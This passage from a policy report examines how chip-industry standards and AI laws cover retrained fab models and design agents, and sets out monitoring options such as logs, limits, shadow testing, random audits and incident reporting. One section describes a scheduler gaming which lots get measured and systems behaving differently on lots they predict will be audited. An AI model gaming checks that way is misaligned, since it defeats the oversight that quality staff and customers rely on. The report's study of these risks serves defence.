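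The German electronics association ZVEI has a more detailed guideline for chips used in cars, *Customer Notifications of Product and/or Process Changes (PCN) of Electronic Components* (2024). It requires a supplier to send a notice whenever it moves wafer production to another fab or changes a chip's active circuitry. For "tuning within process specification", the supplier must send one only if it sees a potential impact on the product or the customer. Analog Devices' *Delta Qualification Matrix* (2019), a form based on an earlier version of the guideline, gives "process control" as an example of tuning that needs no notice.

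A retrained process-control model would probably count as tuning of this kind. The supplier will rarely expect it to make the chips worse, but it still could. Ho (2016), in a report for American space programmes, warns that process changes intended as improvements keep contributing to expensive failures.

ZVEI treats some reductions in measurement the same way. In its table for passive components, such as capacitors, a supplier that relaxes its monitoring or sampling needs to send a notice only if it sees a potential impact. If a chipmaker applied the same reasoning to virtual metrology, it could replace measurements with predictions without sending a notice.

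A customer can close this gap by contract, since ZVEI requires notice of any change that affects an agreed technical term. The customer could reasonably ask for notice when a model first takes control of a setting, when it receives a new kind of input, or when the fab widens the model's limits. Asking for 90 days' notice of every retraining would be impractical, because a fab that retrained a model weekly would have about 13 notices pending at any time.

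The notice rules concern changes to a product that customers already buy, so they would cover a revised circuit whether a person or software revised it. They would not normally cover the choice of software, such as a new design agent, for designing a new chip.

### Quality rules for car chips

IATF 16949, the car industry's quality management standard, requires a company to keep a list of its process controls and periodically review the approved alternatives to them, according to a clause quoted by a user on the Elsmar quality forum. Advisera (2017), a compliance consultancy, interprets this to mean that customers must approve the alternatives.

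If a fab's list includes a physical measurement of film thickness, the fab would probably need approval to use a model's predictions as an alternative, on Advisera's reading. It is less clear that the fab would need approval again when it retrained the model, because the method on the list would stay the same.

IATF, which owns the standard, plans to publish a second edition in mid-2027. IATF (2026) lists five priorities for it, including the quality of embedded software and better change management when companies launch new products. None mentions AI or machine learning. IATF scheduled outside feedback for 2026 and final validation for 2027, so chipmakers and their customers have little time left to ask for a rule on retraining.

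### Security standards for fab machines

SEMI published two security standards for fab equipment in early 2022. E187 sets basic requirements for operating systems, networks, malware protection and security monitoring. E188 concerns malware that suppliers might introduce when they install, upgrade or repair a machine, which is how a virus reached TSMC's fabs in 2018. SEMI describes its standards as voluntary, but buyers can require them. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Understanding the Relationship Between SEMI E187 and ISA/IEC 62443* notes that purchasing specifications commonly refer to E187.

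Both standards leave out much of the software relevant here. E187 applies to Windows and Linux computers on fab machines, but not to factory systems such as manufacturing execution systems, which track lots through production. E188 has a similar exclusion, according to Intertek's *SEMI E188*. Neither standard would therefore cover a scheduler on the factory's own servers. They could cover a model that a supplier installs on an etching machine's computer, but a malware scan can't show whether the model predicts accurately or contains a backdoor.

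Taiwan has added a certification scheme for machines that meet E187. The Administration for Digital Industries and SEMI's *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026) requires the supplier to report any modification of a certified machine to the certifier, "regardless of the nature of the change". Taken literally, this requirement covers a retrained model on the machine's computer. The certifier then decides whether the change needs a formal application, but it considers the effect on security functions and orders new tests only if that effect is significant. It would not order tests just because a retrained model began making films 2 nm too thin.

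SEMI has been working on a broader version of E187. The plan, *Revision to E187-0122 Specification for Cybersecurity of Fab Equipment* (2024), adds "application change management" and set a target of approval by the end of 2025, but SEMI does not appear to have published the revision yet. Depending on its wording, the revision could become the first of these equipment standards to specify how a supplier should handle a new version of a model.

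### NIST's draft profile

The American standards agency NIST has drafted advice that fits retraining better. In *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile*, Lynn, Baks and colleagues (2025) advise manufacturers to review, authorise, test, validate and document changes to a manufacturing system before using them in production. The draft warns that changes in a fab can significantly affect quality and yield.

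This advice covers a retrained model or a new agent if the fab treats it as part of the manufacturing system, as it should when the software can change a machine's settings. But the passage on changes does not mention learned models, so a fab could decide that retraining is routine operation. The profile (IR 8546) is voluntary, and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describes it as still in development.

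| Rule | Status | Does a retrained model need review? | Does a new agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-STD-046 | Current edition from November 2025 | Probably only if the supplier expects an effect on the product | Probably only if the supplier expects an effect on an existing product |
| IATF 16949 | In use; second edition planned for mid-2027 | Unclear | Probably, if it replaces a listed control |
| SEMI E187 | Voluntary; revision planned | In Taiwan's scheme, the certifier must hear of it if it is on a certified machine | In Taiwan's scheme, yes, if it is on a certified machine |
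| SEMI E188 | Voluntary | Only for malware, when a supplier installs it | Only for malware, when a supplier installs it |
| NIST IR 8546 | Voluntary draft | Yes, if the fab counts it as part of the manufacturing system | Yes, if the fab counts it as part of the manufacturing system |

### AI laws and chip laws

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water, but not fab control or chip design. Two provisions could still affect a fab. The list covers software that assigns work to people on the basis of their individual behaviour, which might include a system that allocates repair jobs to technicians. The 2024 text also covers AI used as a safety component in some kinds of machinery, for example to stop a robot from hitting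 somebody.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required some reporting since 11 September 2026, according to an article for SEMI by Fahad Golra of Agileo Automation, which supplies equipment software. Manufacturers of products with digital elements must give an early warning of certain vulnerabilities and severe incidents within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. This could apply to an attack on a fab machine's software, but probably not to an accidental error in a thickness model, because that is not a security incident.

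American measures on chip security mostly concern where chips come from and where they go. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The defence authorisation act for 2023 restricts federal purchases of products containing chips from certain Chinese makers. Neither measure regulates the software used to design or make chips.

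California's law on frontier models, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It applies to developers such as OpenAI whatever their models are used for, including chip design. But a risk is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a design agent misread the size of a buffer, the harm would normally be far below that threshold.

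None of these laws specifically requires a chipmaker to record, test or report a change to a model that sets process conditions or designs circuits. General laws on contracts, product liability and exports can apply to the resulting chips, and other countries may have stricter rules.

### Options for monitoring

Fabs, designers and their customers could adopt any of the following checks without a new law. Each check detects different problems, so which one to use depends on what the learned system controls.

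| Option | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost | Who should run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of every setting a model changes | Which version made a change, and when | Problems nobody looks for | Staff time | IT staff outside the model's team |
| Fixed limits | Sudden, large changes | Small or slow biases | Some useful corrections blocked | Process engineers |
| Periodic runs under the old rule | A learned system that has stopped helping | Faults that both systems share | Some lost output | Production managers |
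| Random physical measurements | Wafers that differ from the predictions | Flaws the measurement can't show | Measuring time | The quality department |
| Separate verification | Misread specifications and some trojans | Misreadings that both teams share | Engineers' time | A team that can't edit the design |
| Teardown of finished chips | Circuits that differ from the approved layout | Errors in the approved design | Laboratory work and access to secret files | A customer or an outside laboratory |
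| Incident reporting | Patterns across companies | Problems nobody noticed | Legal risk and embarrassment | An industry body or regulator |

### Logs and limits

A useful log records the model's version, its inputs, the old and new settings, and the limits in force at the time. Storing it costs little. At a kilobyte each, records of SK Hynix's first 50 million predictions would fit on a 64-gigabyte memory stick. The main burden is the time people spend reading the log, so the fab should decide in advance which patterns will trigger a review, such as a setting that moves in the same direction for 20 lots in a row.

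Many machines do not even keep good records of what people do. SEMI's *Specification for Equipment Operator Access Management and Monitoring* (2022), a proposed logging standard, notes that machines typically don't identify their operators. A newer standard, E191, requires machines to report details of their operating systems. PDF Solutions' *North America Information Control Committee Winter 2026 Update* (2026) describes plans to expand E191 and says the full scope is undecided. Adding each learned model's version number to these reports would be a small change, and would let a fab see at once which machines had received a new model.

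Logs contain recipes, so trade secrecy is a common objection to sharing them. Instead of handing over the log, a fab could send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of it each day, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a dispute arose later, the fab could show the relevant pages and the auditor could check that nobody had rewritten them.

A fab can set fixed limits without involving an outsider. It should limit both the size of each adjustment and the total distance from the approved recipe. With only the first limit, a model allowed to change a setting by 0.5% per run could move it by about 5% in ten runs. The engineers who set the limits should not be judged on the model's output, or they will be tempted to widen the limits.

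A fab can also use limits to determine which new model versions need a person's approval. Golra points out that a patch that is harmless in an office may affect a machine's timing or the stability of a process, and the same is true of a retrained model. Having an engineer study every version would cause delay, during which the old model might be drifting. The fab could instead run both versions on the same 1,000 recent wafers. If their recommended settings differed by less than an agreed amount, the new version could go into use automatically. An engineer would review larger differences.

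### Returning to the old rule

A fab can check whether a learned scheduler still helps by occasionally switching it off and using the old rule. If the scheduler raises output by 2%, using the old rule for one week in 20 lowers output by about 0.1%, which costs a fab with annual sales of $5 billion about $5 million a year. If the scheduler raises output by only 0.2%, the test costs about $500,000 a year. Managers who object that the test is too expensive are therefore assuming that the scheduler works very well, which is what the test would check.

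Testing one week in 20 gives only two or three test weeks a year. That is enough to notice that a scheduler has become much worse than the old rule, but not enough to measure a small decline. A fab that wants a precise answer has to test more often, at least for the first year.

Manufacturers can instead keep the old rule in shadow mode, as Micron did with its new agents before trusting them, and have staff investigate large disagreements. This reduces output very little, though a disagreement doesn't show which system was right.

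### How many lots to audit

Physical measurements are the best check on a process controller, and the fab has to decide how many to make. A small bias that affects every wafer is hard to tell from noise, and the fab may miss a fault that affects only a few lots because it never measures any of them.

Let p be the share of lots affected and n the number of lots the fab audits at random. If the test always reveals the fault, the chance of finding at least one affected lot is

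1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of lots are affected, auditing 100 lots gives a 63% chance of finding at least one affected lot (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and auditing 300 gives a 95% chance. The formula assumes that the fab makes many more lots than it audits.

| Share of lots affected | Chance that 100 audits find one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

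The fab needs about 3/p audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, where p is the fault rate. It needs more if the test can miss faults. At a 1% fault rate, a test that detects a fault only half the time gives a 78% chance of finding one in 300 audits, and the fab needs about 600 audits to reach 95%.

A large fab might start 50,000 wafers a month, or 2,000 lots. If it audited 100 lots a month, it would take three months to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of lots. By then about 60 affected lots, or 1,500 wafers, would have gone through. Random audits therefore limit the damage from a rare fault but do not prevent it, and they are a poor way to look for a fault in one lot per thousand.

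The extra time looks manageable. If each audit takes half an hour on a measuring machine, 100 audits a month would use 50 hours, about 7% of one machine's time. Each audited lot would also be delayed by half an hour, which matters little in a process that takes 12 weeks or more. The exception is a step with a waiting-time limit, where the fab should measure either before the waiting period starts or after the next step.

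### Who chooses the sample

These calculations fail if the audited system can influence which lots the fab measures. Suppose affected lots are only a tenth as likely as others to enter the sample. The fab then finds a fault in about 0.1% of its audits instead of 1%, and the chance that 300 audits reveal the problem drops from 95% to about 26%. If affected lots never enter the sample, no number of audits will find them, and each clean result will look like more evidence of safety.

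This can happen without the system intending any deception. A scheduler rewarded for throughput might learn to send fewer difficult lots to measurement, because those lots often end up on hold. A virtual metrology model might trigger measurements only where its predictions are uncertain, and so miss the wafers for which its predictions are confident but wrong.

If a system can predict which lots will be measured, such as every 25th one, it can treat those lots differently. This is almost as bad as letting it choose the sample. The quality department should therefore draw lots with its own random numbers, after the machine has finished with them, and keep the draw out of the model's data. Targeted measurements are still worth making on new products or recently repaired machines, where faults are more likely. The fab should make these in addition to the random sample and count them separately.

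### Checking designs and finished chips

Random sampling works less well for chip design, because a chip has far fewer blocks than a fab has wafer lots. Suppose an agent writes 60 blocks and makes a serious mistake in three. A second team that verifies six random blocks has only a 28% chance of including at least one of the three. Verifying 20 raises the chance to 71%, but if verification takes half of all project work, it also adds roughly a sixth to the project's workload. Most companies would do better to check a few random blocks and concentrate the rest of the effort on places where two blocks depend on the same number.

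The second team can work while layout proceeds, which reduces the delay, but it must be independent. Lynn and colleagues recommend that people who assess a fab's security have no conflict of interest over the system's development or operation. Taiwan's scheme bars anyone who tested a machine in the past year from deciding on its certificate. A chip designer could adopt a similar rule for engineers who had supervised the agent.

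Teardown is the only option in the table that examines the finished circuit directly. The laboratory removes the chip's layers one by one, photographs them and compares the pictures with the approved layout. One chip can be enough if the fault is in every copy, but finding a change made to 1% of chips would again require about 300. Teardown destroys each chip and requires specialists with expensive microscopes, so 300 teardowns would rarely be practical. The laboratory also needs the layout, which is among a chip designer's most valuable secrets. Teardown therefore makes most sense for a few chips from each design that governments or AI developers depend on heavily. It would not find a design error caused by misreading the specification, because the chip would still match the approved layout.

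### Reporting incidents

If a shared design tool causes one strange bug at each of eight companies, each company may blame bad luck, and only somebody who sees all eight reports is likely to suspect the tool. A useful report could be short, giving the software's version, the kind of decision it made, which check missed the mistake and how somebody found it. It would not need manufacturing recipes or circuit code.

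Companies will still worry about lawsuits and competitors. Taiwan's certification scheme offers a partial solution. The certifier and laboratory keep their records confidential, and the scheme's owners receive them with confidential details removed unless the applicant consents to share them. An incident register could work the same way. The 24-hour deadline in European law suits an attack, which may be spreading, but would be too short to explain a process fault. A company could report the fault within days and add the cause months later, if it finds one.

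Voluntary registers tend to attract companies that are already careful. Governments that subsidise fabs could make participation a condition of the subsidies. Electronic Design's *How to Secure a Semiconductor Fab* reports that Japan's industry ministry has indicated that it may make compliance with its security guidelines for fabs a condition of subsidies. A government could also require incident reports and random measurements in this way, without having to decide how any particular model should work.
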